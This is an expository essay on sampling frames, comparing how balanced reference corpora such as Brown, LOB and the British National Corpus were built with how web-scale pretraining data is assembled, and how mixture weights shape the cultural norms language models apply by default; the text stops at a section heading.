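# Sampling Frames for Pretraining Data and the Cultural Norms Language Models Learn

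## Sampling frames, pretraining data and cultural norms

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. Survey statisticians use frames so that a few hundred interviews can represent a whole population, and linguists borrowed the method in the 1960s to build collections of text, known as corpora, that could represent a language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from much larger corpora, but their developers rarely start from a frame. They copy what they can from the web, clean it, and train on what remains.

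In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. It learns grammar this way, along with conventions such as which number to call in an emergency, at what age people may drink, and whether grown children should live with their parents. These conventions differ between societies, and some societies have put far more text online than others. People therefore disagree about whether developers should decide in advance how much text each society contributes, much as the corpus builders did for each type of writing, or accept the proportions found on the web.

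### Populations, frames and quotas

Suppose a town council wants to know what residents think of a new bypass. Its target population might be all adults living inside the town boundary on 1 May. Under the definitions in Statistics Canada's teaching text *3.2 Sampling*, the council must first specify the kind of unit, the place and the period. It then needs a way to reach these people. If it uses the voter roll, which is readily available, the roll is its sampling frame. A good frame is complete and up to date, lists everyone once, and lists nobody outside the target population.

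Voter rolls do poorly by that standard. The UK Electoral Commission estimated in its *Report on the accuracy and completeness of the electoral registers* (2023) that the 2022 parliamentary register in Great Britain was 86% complete, with young people, private renters and recent movers among those least likely to be registered correctly. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Modernising Electoral Registration* (2026), the rolls included 65% of private renters and 95% of owner-occupiers, or 88% of those with a mortgage.

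At those rates, an imaginary town of 10,000 adults, made up of 3,000 private renters and 7,000 owner-occupiers without mortgages, would have 1,950 renters and 6,650 owners on the roll. The roll would list 8,600 people, or 86% of the town's adults. Renters make up 30% of the town but just under 23% of the roll, so a random draw of 500 names would contain about 113 renters instead of 150. Drawing 5,000 names would not correct the imbalance, because the error is in the list.

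Statistics Canada's *Sampling* defines random sampling strictly, requiring that every unit in the survey population have a known chance of selection greater than zero. The town's unlisted renters have no chance of selection. Convenience sampling takes whoever is nearest, so the chances of selection are unknown. In *7b. Sampling Part 2*, a chapter of a criminology textbook, Hassan imagines a news crew that stops 100 students on a campus and finds 90 in favour of metal detectors, but those 90 had just walked out of a graphic film about school shootings.

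The council could protect itself by dividing the town into renters and owners and sampling each group separately. Each group is a stratum, and the number of interviews the council assigns to a stratum in advance is a quota. Quotas of 150 renters and 350 owners would match the town. With quotas of 250 each, the council would learn more about renters, but the total sample would no longer match the town unless someone reweighted it. To set the quota of 150, the council must know from another source, such as a census, that renters are 30% of the town. A quota also sets how many people to interview but not how to pick them, so the first 150 renters to walk past would fill it, as Hassan points out. Statisticians therefore class ordinary quota surveys as non-probability samples, though *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* notes that they can succeed under certain conditions.

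Linguists applied these sampling ideas to text. According to Lancaster University's *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, the target population for the pioneering Brown corpus was all written English published in the United States in 1961. Its sampling frame was a list of the books and periodicals in two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. A British counterpart, the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, has 500 samples of 2,000 words each in 15 categories. Lancaster University's *Data collection regimes* lists its quotas, which include 80 samples of learned and scientific writing, 44 of press reportage, 17 on religion and 6 of science fiction. A corpus built to fixed quotas so that it can serve as a standard description of a language is called a balanced reference corpus.

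No census of language exists that could justify giving science fiction six samples. Lancaster University calls any claim of balance "largely an act of faith". Corpus builders must also choose whether to sample from what people write, what they read and hear, or what texts exist. The British National Corpus mixes the first two. This choice affects whose norms the corpus reflects. Counting existing texts gives most weight to whoever publishes most, while counting by people could give a large share to a large community that publishes little.

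### How developers assemble a pretraining corpus

The usual starting point for pretraining data is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that an organisation of the same name collects in repeated sweeps. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers took most of its pretraining text from Common Crawl, beginning with 252.6 billion documents. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues give a fuller account of the steps for languages other than English in *FineWeb2* (2025). They took 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and extracted the plain text from each page.

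The next step is language identification. A small, fast classifier uses short runs of characters to assign each document a language and a confidence score. About 40% of the documents were classified as English and went to a separate dataset. For the rest, Penedo and colleagues chose a classifier with 1,880 language labels, because the pipeline discards pages in a language without a label or files them under another language. They set the cut-off for each language from its own distribution of scores. Results were still poor for small languages related to a large one. In some of those corpora, the larger language accounted for more than 90% of the documents until they were filtered again using word lists.

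Filtering removes pages that look like poor text, using mechanical checks such as how often words repeat, how many lines end in punctuation, and whether at least two very common words of the language occur. Penedo and colleagues computed the thresholds for two of their three groups of filters from each language's Wikipedia, where it had one, so pages in those languages were compared with encyclopedia prose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the definition of quality filters as one of the ways developers' own values enter a model, mostly unstated.

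Deduplication finds clusters of near-identical documents and keeps one from each. The Olmo developers did this after filtering, which is the common order. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before filtering so that they could see the effect of each filter on the final data. Deduplication is close to universal. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five web pipelines and shows it in all of them.

Last, developers set mixture weights, the share of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that each source or language supplies. Within a language, Penedo and colleagues repeated some documents up to ten times, favouring those whose duplicate clusters had lost the fewest pages to the filters. Across languages, *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a corpus and model for the eleven official written languages of South Africa, reports trying a more balanced mixture that capped English, then returning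 to the natural distribution because the developers could not spare the usable text.

A mixture weight is arithmetically a quota, but it isn't based on a population. Penedo and colleagues judged their processing steps by training small models and scoring them on reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning, and they say that these tasks did not measure bias or diversity. Their dataset divides five billion documents among 1,868 pairs of language and script. Standard Arabic pages in Arabic script get the same label whether they come from a Cairo law firm or a Moroccan newspaper. In 70% of the pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, so the dataset can include a language but contain almost nothing about its speakers' daily life.

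Lancaster University calls a corpus of this kind "opportunistic", meaning "nothing more nor less than the data that it was possible to gather". It is a convenience sample, however large. Even a random sample from Common Crawl would represent only the pages in that collection.

### Knowing a norm, applying it on request, applying it by default

The national emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. A model may have learned three separate things about it. It may be able to identify the Spanish number, either by picking 112 from a list or by answering a direct question about Spain. It may also apply the number in context, for example by including 112 in a safety notice for a school in Seville without being told to. And it has a default norm, which is the one it applies when no country is mentioned, such as the number it gives when a person simply asks in Spanish for the emergency number.

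A little probability shows how these come apart. Write *q* for the question, *a* for an answer and *s* for a society the questioner might have in mind. Then

P(*a* | *q*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *q*) × P(*a* | *s*, *q*)

The last factor covers whether the model has learned a country's norm and applies it, for example by answering 112 for Spain. The factor before it is an estimate of which country the person asking is from. If the question names Spain, that estimate is one for Spain and zero for every other country. If it names no country, a model that has only been pretrained relies mostly on how often each society appeared in similar text. If the estimate puts 0.7 on countries that use 911 and 0.3 on countries that use 112, a program that always picks the most likely answer will say 911 every time, so a default can be more lopsided than the text that produced it. No model calculates this sum explicitly,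 and later training shifts both factors. Still, the breakdown suggests that mixture weights should matter most for defaults, while knowledge of Spain mainly requires enough text about Spain.

Experiments support this separation, which *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between capabilities and propensities. The paper tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions like the one about the emergency number, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the United States answer 50% of the time on average, compared with the 26% expected from countries sharing the same answer by coincidence. They replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5% of responses, and gave the correct local answer but added the American one in 17.5%. In another 8.7%, as with the reply "911" to the Spanish question, the model chose the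 answer that matches the United States from several that were valid somewhere.

Naming the country recovers much of the missing knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions in English that began "I live in" a given country, then asked the same questions in that country's language without the opening. Models usually scored more than 10 points higher on the English version, and the largest gap was 68 points, for a small model working in Bengali. Because the two versions also differ in language, some of the Bengali gap may reflect the model's weak Bengali. In a cleaner test, putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question shrank the gap dramatically. However, stories written with the country named were more alike and more stereotyped.

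Which of the three abilities an answer reveals also depends on how the researcher asks. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three models scored 22 to 26 points higher on the norms of English-speaking countries than on those of other countries when they wrote freely with no cue. When they chose from fixed options, the gap was at most 11 points, and for one model it slightly reversed. It fell below 4 points when the prompt supplied both the country and its norm. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a similar split for gender. Models reproduced a country's pattern when asked about it but leaned male when they generated media in the local language. Prompts in English that named the country understated the shift. A model can therefore score well on a norm in an English multiple-choice test but seldom apply it for users in Madrid or Delhi.

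### Language, country and culture

The emergency number also shows that the language of a text is a poor guide to whose norms it contains. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 20 countries for Spanish, including the United States, and note that French is an official language in 29. They instead use locales, which pair a language with a region, such as Spanish in Mexico. Existing multilingual datasets tend to blur such regional variants, so *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) collects 41 billion tokens from Portugal's web alone. Sorting by country is no better than sorting by language, because a quota for South Africa would not specify how to divide the text among eleven written languages.

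Culture is a different unit from country or language. Veselovsky and colleagues define it as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group, and they call language a noisy proxy for it. The country is the right stratum for a question about emergency numbers, because the state decides them, but states don't decide whether adult children should live with their parents. Two neighbours in Seville with the same passport and first language may disagree about that, and one of them may agree with a cousin in Buenos Aires. Mor-Lan and colleagues kept to facts with definite answers and left out values and moral norms. Anyone drawing up a frame for pretraining data has to decide which of these units to count, and language, which pipelines already record, fits the disputed norms least closely.

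### Four answers

Developers could build a corpus to a sampling frame, naming the target population and setting a quota for each stratum before they collect any text. They could instead collect web text at scale, on the view that a model gains more from additional text than from balanced text. They could also leave the proportions alone and label the sources. *MAPLE* (2026) did this in its experiments by placing each news article's web address, country and continent before the text so that the model could use them as cues. Or they could set norms after pretraining, using instructions and human preferences to shape how the model responds. Ziems and colleagues reject leaving norms to this stage because they want developers to attend to human values at every stage.

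## What balanced reference corpora achieved and what they cost

Linguists have collected text to quotas since the early 1960s, mostly in English. A team at Brown University compiled the Brown corpus in 1964 from 500 samples of 2,000 words each, about a million words in total. According to Váradi's critical survey, *Corpus Linguistics*, a panel of experts divided published American prose into 15 categories and decided how many samples each should have. The compilers then used random numbers to choose titles within each category and a passage within each title.

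The British team behind the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus (LOB) copied this plan for texts from the same year, 1961. They kept twelve of the fifteen quotas and moved four samples out of popular lore, two to hobbies and leisure and two to essays and biography. Váradi attributes the changes to peculiarities of British culture and says he knows of no public argument for the original ratios. The British team also had a better sampling frame. They drew books from the index of the British National Bibliography and periodicals from a press directory, according to a 1993 article by the linguist Douglas Biber, reprinted in part in the textbook unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*. Those lists came closer to covering everything in print than the holdings of two libraries in Providence did.

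Even here the compilers departed from random selection. When an article ran to fewer than 2,000 words, they filled the sample with the next article that matched it in style and subject. For this reason VARIENG's *Sampling Techniques*, which draws on the manual for F-LOB, a later corpus in the family, denies that the press sections of Brown and LOB are representative in the strict statistical sense. F-LOB repeats LOB with texts from 1991. Its compilers wanted a close match with LOB more than a fair sample of 1991, so they went back to the same newspapers and magazines where they could and looked for books on equivalent topics.

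### One design for several countries

Other teams built corpora on the Brown plan for Indian, Australian and New Zealand English. The International Corpus of English then extended the principle to the major international varieties, with a similarly designed component for each, as Aston and Burnard describe in their 1998 handbook to the British National Corpus. The British component has a million words of speech and writing from the 1990s. A family of corpora like this is stratified first by country and then by type of text. New Zealand's corpus follows the same plan as India's, although India has several hundred times as many people.

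Matching the genres in two corpora rules out genre mix as an explanation for differences between two countries' texts. If Brown had contained more novels than LOB, it could have had more dialogue for that reason alone. Because the genre quotas nearly coincide, Hofland and Johansson could compare word counts directly. They found that 49 of the 50 most frequent words were the same in both corpora. Among less frequent words, the British texts had more "tea" and "London", and the American texts had more "coffee" and "Chicago".

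Geoffrey Leech and a co-author took this further by looking for cultural differences. Brown had noticeably more military words, such as "enemy" and "missile". LOB had more words of doubt and concession, such as "perhaps", "unlikely" and "although", which they tentatively linked to a stereotype of the indecisive Briton. They were cautious about all these findings. A million words contain only about 50,000 different ones, and most of those occur so rarely that a few texts can skew their counts. One year's news can also affect the counts, and both corpora sample 1961, the year of the Bay of Pigs landing and the Berlin Wall. Some words need checking individually because their meanings vary, such as "tea", which is also a meal in parts of Britain.

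So a country-by-country frame can pick up traces of culture, at least in what people write about, but only in one language. The Indian corpus covers Indian English and leaves out everything Indians publish in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Within each country, the Brown plan also leaves out anything publishers chose not to print.

### Targets and results in the British National Corpus

The British National Corpus (BNC) was a hundred times the size of Brown. Burnard (1996) recounts in *Using SGML for Linguistic Analysis* that a consortium of dictionary publishers and research centres built it over four years, with government money and support from the British Library. Few publishers produced digital text at the time. Hawtin (2018) explains in a thesis on the successor corpus, *The Written British National Corpus 2014*, that corpus builders therefore tended to include whatever someone had already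 digitised, without much thought about what it represented. The BNC team instead set targets before collecting anything, then looked for texts to meet them.

The *BNC User Reference Guide* (2007) documents the British National Corpus's targets and the outcome. The designers wanted the written text to be 75% informative and 25% imaginative. They also wanted 60% of it to come from books, 30% from periodicals and 10% from other sources, such as leaflets, letters, school essays and television scripts. They set these two groups of targets independently, so there was no quota for fiction from magazines, for example. Their evidence suggested that imaginative writing made up well under 25% of published output, but they raised its share because of literature's cultural influence. They agreed among themselves on percentages for the eight informative subject fields, from pure science to leisure, loosely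 following two decades of British publishing figures.

No single list of British writing could serve as a frame. Library studies students in Leeds drew titles for half the books at random from *Whitaker's Books in Print* for 1992. They accepted a book only if a British publisher had issued it, it contained enough continuous text, it fell within the dates and it cost less than a set price. The team then removed authors from outside the United Kingdom. It chose the other half to fill the targets, using bestseller lists, literary prizes and library loan records, with a limit of 120,000 words per author. When some subjects still seemed to have too few books, the team chose from those that students at seven universities borrowed most often. The team used the random half to check the categories for the other half.

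For unpublished writing, the designers resorted to what the guide calls "intuitive estimates". For conversation, they sampled people instead of texts. Interviewers recruited 124 people aged 15 or over across the country, aiming for equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each age group and from each of four social classes. Each recruit carried a tape recorder for up to a week, told the other speakers afterwards that they had been recorded, and erased the recording if anyone objected. This produced about 700 hours of tape. Few people give lectures or argue in court, so this sample would have contained almost no such speech. The designers therefore added a second part for formal settings, divided equally among education, business, public institutions and leisure.

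The table compares the targets with what the team collected. AB and DE are the top and bottom groups on the social class scale used in British market research.

| Part of the corpus | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and speech | 90% and 10% | 89% and 11% of words |
| Informative and imaginative writing | 75% and 25% | 81% and 19% of words |
| Books, periodicals, other writing | 60%, 30%, 10% | 57%, 33%, 10% of words |
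| Conversation: men and women recording | Equal numbers | 73 and 75 people; 41% and 58% of words |
| Conversation: classes AB, C1, C2, DE | Equal numbers | 59, 36, 31 and 20 people; 32%, 26%, 26% and 15% of words |
| Formal speech: education, business, public, leisure | 25% each | 27%, 21%, 27%, 25% of words |

The counts of people add up to more than 124 because they include teenagers recorded for a separate project at the University of Bergen. Even allowing for that, the class quota failed, since nearly three times as many people from the top class as from the bottom one contributed recordings. The quota for sex balanced the number of men and women but not the number of words, because the women's tapes yielded more transcribed talk than the men's.

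Imaginative writing made up 19% of words, short of the 25% target, but its share depends on the unit counted. The same texts are 15% of the written documents and 27% of the written sentences, since their sentences average about 12 words and those in the other texts nearly 20. A quota therefore has to specify a unit as well as a percentage. The same is true for pretraining mixtures, because equal numbers of documents from two languages can contain very unequal numbers of tokens.

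On the whole, though, the team came close to its written targets, which shows that a group can plan the composition of a hundred-million-word corpus and more or less achieve it.

### What the quotas left open

The BNC's designers chose written texts by subject field, date and medium. They also recorded other facts about the texts, such as the author's age, but used these only as a loose check when choosing among several suitable texts. They noted an author's details when these were easy to find, for instance on a dust jacket. As a result, the author's age is unknown for 75% of written words, place of residence for 65% and sex for 41%. In the texts the team could assign to one sex, men wrote about twice as many words as women.

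Publishers in the south of England issued 67% of the written words in the British National Corpus. Publishers in the Midlands issued 3%, and those in the region labelled "north" in the corpus guide issued 4%. Another 17% have no recorded place of publication. A London firm may well print a novelist from Glasgow or Leeds, so these figures aren't enough to establish that the corpus leans toward southern opinions. But nobody can rule out such a lean from the corpus's own records, because they don't include where most of the authors lived.

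The quotas thus set how much of the corpus would be about religion, business or the arts, but did little to determine whose religion or whose view of business it would include. The field of "belief and thought" received 146 texts and 3.5% of written words, and a team could fill such a quota with texts from one denomination or from twenty. The collectors did sample sermons from different denominations for the recordings of formal speech. They drew a sample of people only for the conversations, which supply 4.3% of all words.

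The practical obstacle to controlling combinations of criteria was the amount of text needed. In *Corpus and Text*, Sinclair (2004) explains that each yes-or-no criterion a designer crosses with the others doubles the number of cells to fill. Four criteria make sixteen cells, which require sixteen million words at a minimum of a million per cell. The BNC had nine subject fields and five media. Had its designers crossed these and then split every cell by the author's sex, by north and south, and by under and over 45, they would have had 360 cells. At a million words each, these would fill a corpus more than three times the size of the BNC, and some combinations would hardly exist in print. Setting each group of targets independently, as the designers did, avoids multiplying the cells but gives no control over the combinations.

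A user who selects the northern women in the corpus can't assume that they represent northern women in general. Sinclair warns researchers to contrast only the parts of a corpus that its builders designed for contrast. A component may be large enough for its role in the whole corpus and still be a poor sample of its own language variety.

Sinclair also remarks that the early corpora "were normative in their aims", meaning that their designers wanted something close to standard English. Because they used only published work, they left out most of the varieties that differ from it. He adds that most large reference corpora since then have followed a similar policy, so that their examples can serve as models for other users. His point concerns norms of language more than norms of conduct, but a rule that admits only published prose affects both, because it selects for people who get published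 and for what their editors accept.

He illustrates the problem with *The Sun*, reportedly the publication an ordinary English citizen was most likely to look at. A corpus of what people read should perhaps contain more of it than of anything else. If designers refuse because they consider its style a poor model, they are prescribing usage, and their corpus may end up reflecting their own preferences. Tabloids make up just 0.7% of the BNC (Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery, 2021, *The Written British National Corpus 2014*). The guide gives a different reason for limiting bestsellers and mass-circulation titles, which is that a few of them would crowd out the variety. Either way, the designers gave the most widely read papers a small place in a corpus meant to reflect what people read as well as what they write.

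### Range or proportion

Linguists disagree about whether such a departure from actual use is a fault. In ordinary statistics, a sample is representative if its parts occur in the same proportions as in the population. In his 1993 article, Biber instead called a corpus representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variability in the language. This includes variation in text types and in linguistic patterns, such as how the use of a grammatical form varies within a text and between text types.

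Biber argued that proportional samples leave out much of the variation among registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or academic writing. He supposed that conversation might make up 90% of the texts in a language. A proportional sample of 500 texts would then contain 450 conversations and 50 examples of everything else, and a linguist would learn very little from the last few hundred conversations. Chance would decide whether rarer registers appeared at all. If one text in 500 is a sermon, a random draw of 500 texts has a 37% probability of containing no sermon, whereas a quota would guarantee one.

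Stratified samples also tend to be more precise, because texts in the same category resemble each other more than they resemble texts in other categories. If *W* is the variance within categories, *B* the variance between them and *n* the number of texts, then, for a very large population,

variance of an average from a simple random sample = (*W* + *B*) / *n*

variance of an average from a proportionally stratified sample = *W* / *n*

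Fixing the number of texts per category removes *B* from the error. But the second line holds only if the categories have their true shares or someone reweights the result to match them. Biber accepted that nobody can know the true shares of text types in advance, but he thought this mattered little because he considered proportional samples the wrong goal. He argued that books, newspapers and news broadcasts influence people far out of proportion to their numbers, and that a corpus should have room for them.

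Váradi objects to nearly every step. He points out that humour has nine of Brown's 500 samples, so Brown represents it in the usual sense only if humour was 1.8% of everything written in the United States that year. Measuring that share would take a representative sample of American writing, which is what the builders were trying to produce. Biber offers no way to measure influence, so someone has to judge how large each quota should be. Váradi thinks that careful random selection within the categories then does little good. He also considers it misleading to keep the word "representative" while changing its definition, since both the public and statisticians will take it in the old sense.

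How much the disagreement matters depends on what one wants from the corpus. Take the word "I", which Aston and Burnard report is the most common word in English speech, whereas in writing the most common is "the". Suppose, with invented figures, that "I" occurs 50 times per thousand words in speech and 5 times in writing. A corpus with enough of both will show those two rates accurately whatever its proportions. The rate for English as a whole is another matter:

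overall rate = (share of speech × 50) + (share of writing × 5)

The overall rate is 9.5 per thousand with 10% speech, roughly the BNC's share, and 45.5 with 90%. Biber's kind of corpus is good for measuring the rate within each register, but Váradi is right that it can't supply each register's share.

A corpus built for range can supply enough text about each society for a language model to learn its conventions. But building for range doesn't justify the relative amounts of text about each society, which matter most for the norms the model follows by default.

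Most people who have built such corpora concede Váradi's main point. Atkins, Clear and Ostler's 1992 article, which *Corpus representativeness and balance* also reprints in part, doubted that standard sampling theory applied to a general corpus, because the population has no clear boundary, there is no obvious unit to sample, and a critic can always find some feature that the sample covers badly. Sinclair denies that an unlimited population has any "correct proportions", but keeps representativeness and balance as guiding aims. Lou Burnard, an editor of the BNC, later wrote that nobody could reasonably call it statistically representative of the whole language (quoted in Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017, *The Spoken BNC2014*).

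Váradi allows one way to avoid the circularity. A census counts people by age, sex and education, so a researcher can draw a representative sample of speakers and record everything they say. The BNC's designers tried this for conversation, but gave the classes equal quotas instead of matching them to the population. Biber rejected the method for a whole corpus because it would miss the text types that few people produce. That is a serious loss for someone who cares mainly about grammar, but conversations may be the most useful part of a corpus for learning what ordinary people take for granted. They are also the most expensive part to collect.

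### What it cost

The BNC had a budget of more than a million pounds, according to *BNC Design Model Past its Sell-By* (Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell, 2007). That is at least a penny a word, at early-1990s prices. REF's *Corpus Research*, a case study submitted to Britain's national assessment of university research, lists a grant of £271,000 for labelling each word in the BNC with its part of speech, and another of £200,000 for improving the labels.

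Burnard, quoted by Love and colleagues, made a rough guess that a million words of natural speech cost at least ten times as much to collect and transcribe as another million words of newspaper text. Love and colleagues expect the gap to have widened since, because newspapers are now online. If all writing had been as cheap as newspaper text, the 10% of the BNC that is speech would still have taken more than half the collection budget, and an equal split between speech and writing would have cost nearly three times as much as the chosen split. The designers and most corpus linguists agreed that an ideal corpus would contain a high proportion of speech, but the guide gives cost as the reason for stopping at 10%. Cost also limited the number of recruits, because a thousand would have given better statistics but left the team with 50 to 100 million words to transcribe.

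Kilgarriff and colleagues, one of whom had helped design the corpus, describe the text-type quotas as reasonable but not objective, because a committee set them and took into account the cost of gathering each type. The quotas therefore reflect both what the designers thought English consisted of and what they could afford, and a reader can't fully separate the two from the final percentages.

The same source describes getting permission from authors and publishers as the most painful part of the work. Despite a carefully drafted standard request, some rights holders refused and others never answered, even after reminders, so the team had to drop or replace their texts. Statisticians would call this non-response. It turned a random sample of *Whitaker's* into a sample of the books whose owners agreed, and the guide does not give the number of refusals. For copyright reasons, the team also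 cut about a tenth from most texts short enough to include whole. In 1996, researchers could obtain a licence for the corpus only within the European Union.

Copyright limited corpus building more in the United States. The team behind the American National Corpus, planned as a counterpart to the BNC, looked only for material that copyright did not protect. Brezina and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the texts available and significantly hindered the project. Even when a sampling frame lists every kind of writing in a country, the law can leave many of its strata nearly empty.

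### What later builders kept and what users gained

Two decades after the BNC, a group at Lancaster University built a successor. They started the written part with a small budget and no participating publishers, but they could use exceptions in British copyright law for non-commercial research, open-access books and journals, and software that the first team had to develop. They again set quotas for each type of text, but changed nearly all the percentages. The design gives academic prose, fiction, newspapers and magazines 20% each of the whole corpus, compared with shares of 8% to 17% in 1994. Electronic writing such as blogs, tweets and text messages gets 5%, up from 0.2%.

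Brezina and colleagues wanted each category to be large enough to study by itself. They don't claim that Britons read or write equal amounts of each, and they describe the corpus as "a linguistic, not a sociological, sample". They could use stratified random sampling for about 60% of it. For the rest, no list of the population existed, so they watched for known kinds of bias, including a preference for texts that are easy to get or free of copyright. To decide what counted as British, they checked novelists' profiles, accepted academic authors who worked at a British university, and took anonymous reviews and forum posts from websites with addresses ending in .uk. University affiliation and web address are loose proxies, because they would include a Brazilian chemist working at a university in Leeds and exclude a reviewer from Cardiff who posts on an American site.

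For conversation, the Lancaster group and Cambridge University Press gave up fixed quotas. Volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones, and the team accepted what they sent while monitoring the mix of speakers. When it saw too few older speakers, for example, it could advertise to them on social media. This yielded 11.5 million words from 668 speakers, more than twice the conversation in the first BNC. The balance was also somewhat better, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were still underrepresented. Love and colleagues defend the approach on grounds of cost and add that the earlier team had done much the same in practice, collecting as much speech as it could and accepting the imbalances. The method falls between a sampling frame and a convenience sample, because a team must know which groups to expect before it can notice that one is missing.

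Collecting the text still took considerable labour. Hawtin wrote *The British National Corpus Revisited* while the work was under way. She accepts that a web crawler could gather as much text in hours as the project would in years, but argues for collecting by hand because people can check more reliably than a classifier whether an author is British, and can negotiate for published books, which a crawl does not reach. Kilgarriff and colleagues had already concluded in 2007 that the web made the BNC's design a poor model for new projects.

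The best evidence in favour of these corpora is how much researchers have used them. Love and colleagues searched their university library's catalogue and found about 3,000 publications that used the BNC, against 300 for the British part of the International Corpus of English and 54 for a large collection of conversations that its publisher does not share. They call the count a crude measure, and it reflects access as much as balance. The BNC is free, whereas a licence for the British part of the international corpus cost more than £400. Still, researchers kept using the BNC even though larger and newer collections were available. Hawtin searched the same catalogue separately for her thesis and found that almost 60% of the works mentioning the BNC had appeared since 2010.

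Documentation let researchers work around flawed quotas in one early corpus. In the early 1980s, a sponsor of the collection that grew into the Bank of English, a large corpus for making dictionaries, asked for plenty of "good writing", so the builders included a lot of literary fiction. When Sinclair and his colleagues came to write a grammar for learners, they found too many of novelists' habits in the data, such as having characters wail, bark or grin their lines instead of saying them. Because the builders had recorded what they included and why, the grammarians could trace the bias and roughly correct for it.

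A corpus can become dated while researchers are still using it. Love and colleagues show that researchers still treated the BNC's conversations from the early 1990s as present-day English, although the speakers wonder whether John Major will be elected and suggest putting on a video. More than 90% of the BNC's words date from 1985 to 1993, and one text gives the number of internet users worldwide as about twenty million. The designers chose their strata before anyone could have known that blogs or social media would need their own.

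## The case for building pretraining data to a sampling frame

The builders of the British National Corpus could say what they wanted it to represent, even where they missed their targets. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of language models should be able to do the same. The paper treats every language model as a model of some variety of language, meaning a population of texts that share a social background, a situation of use and a period. Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are one variety, and English as a whole is a much larger one. Any corpus is a sample of some variety, whether or not anyone chose that variety. On this view, many of a model's faults arise because its developers collected a different variety from the one they had in mind.

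Suppose developers want a model of American English but train it mostly on text by highly educated, middle-class white Americans from the big coastal cities. Grieve and colleagues expect such a model to misread other Americans more often, and to portray them more negatively because the training data contains little of what they wrote about themselves. They think a balanced corpus would bring a model closer to the values of society at large without anyone having to list those values first. Developers would decide how much text to take from each group, and the model would learn each group's norms from that text.

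This division of labour is attractive, but Grieve and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical models, so it remains a prediction. They also accept that a socially balanced corpus of English would still contain racist text, because some people write it. They propose giving extra weight to groups that society has disadvantaged or whose outlook it wants to encourage, so whoever sets the weights is choosing norms fairly directly.

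### Why more text does not cure selection

Supporters of a frame have to explain why developers can't simply collect more. Their best explanation comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity in question varies across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between that quantity and being in the sample. If people who hold a view are a little less likely to answer a survey, ρ is slightly negative. Random selection keeps ρ tiny, at around 1/√*N* for a population of *N*, but it can be larger when people select themselves.

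Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. From a large election survey he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Take an electorate that splits evenly between Trump and everyone else. A correlation of that size arises if 0.95% of his supporters answer and 1.05% of the others do. His share of the answers is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.05), or 47.5%, and the formula gives the same error of 2.5 points:

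−0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

A random sample of 400 people would typically miss by 2.5 points too, so the 2.3 million answers carry about as much information about Trump's share as 400 random ones. Meng summarizes the problem as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Someone who mistook the 2.3 million answers for a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, when the proper figure is about 5.

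In general, the equivalent random sample has about *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/ρ² members. If the correlation stayed the same, doubling the polls to 2% of voters would raise the equivalent sample from 400 to about 800, whereas halving the correlation instead would raise it to 1,600. Size does overcome bias as *f* approaches one. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, grants that a 99% sample gives almost no error even with some bias, but warns that samples that are merely big have great difficulty overcoming bias. No web crawl holds close to 99% of what Spanish speakers say and write.

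In pretraining, texts take the place of voters, and the norms that texts take for granted take the place of voting intentions. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) lists the volume of digital text for six countries, 86.8 billion tokens in all. Spain has only about 15% of the six countries' people but supplies 56% of the text. If each country's text mentioned its own emergency number at the same rate, a model trained on this text alone would give Spain's 112 a probability of about 0.56 when someone asked for the number without naming a country. Training on ten times as much text in the same proportions would not change that probability. Real defaults also seem to depend on text in other languages, since the models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested often gave the American answer.

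The formula is a much weaker argument for a sampling frame once the question names a country. Everyone in Spain has the same emergency number, so within Spain σ is zero, the error is zero however unrepresentative the Spanish pages are, and a few reliable pages are enough. But Spaniards disagree about whether grown children should live with their parents, and σ for a yes-or-no question is largest when opinion splits evenly, so a model asked about Spain may still lean toward the views of Spaniards who publish online. Selection between countries therefore distorts the answers a model gives when no country is named, while selection within a country distorts answers about that country only where its people differ.

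The argument also assumes that someone wants a population average. Meng stresses that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, and the extra text from Spain helps when the goal is to learn Spanish grammar. Developers also can't calculate ρ from the corpus alone, because it contains no record of what the crawl missed. They need outside information about the population, which they can't look for until they have written down which population they mean.

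### What the document would contain

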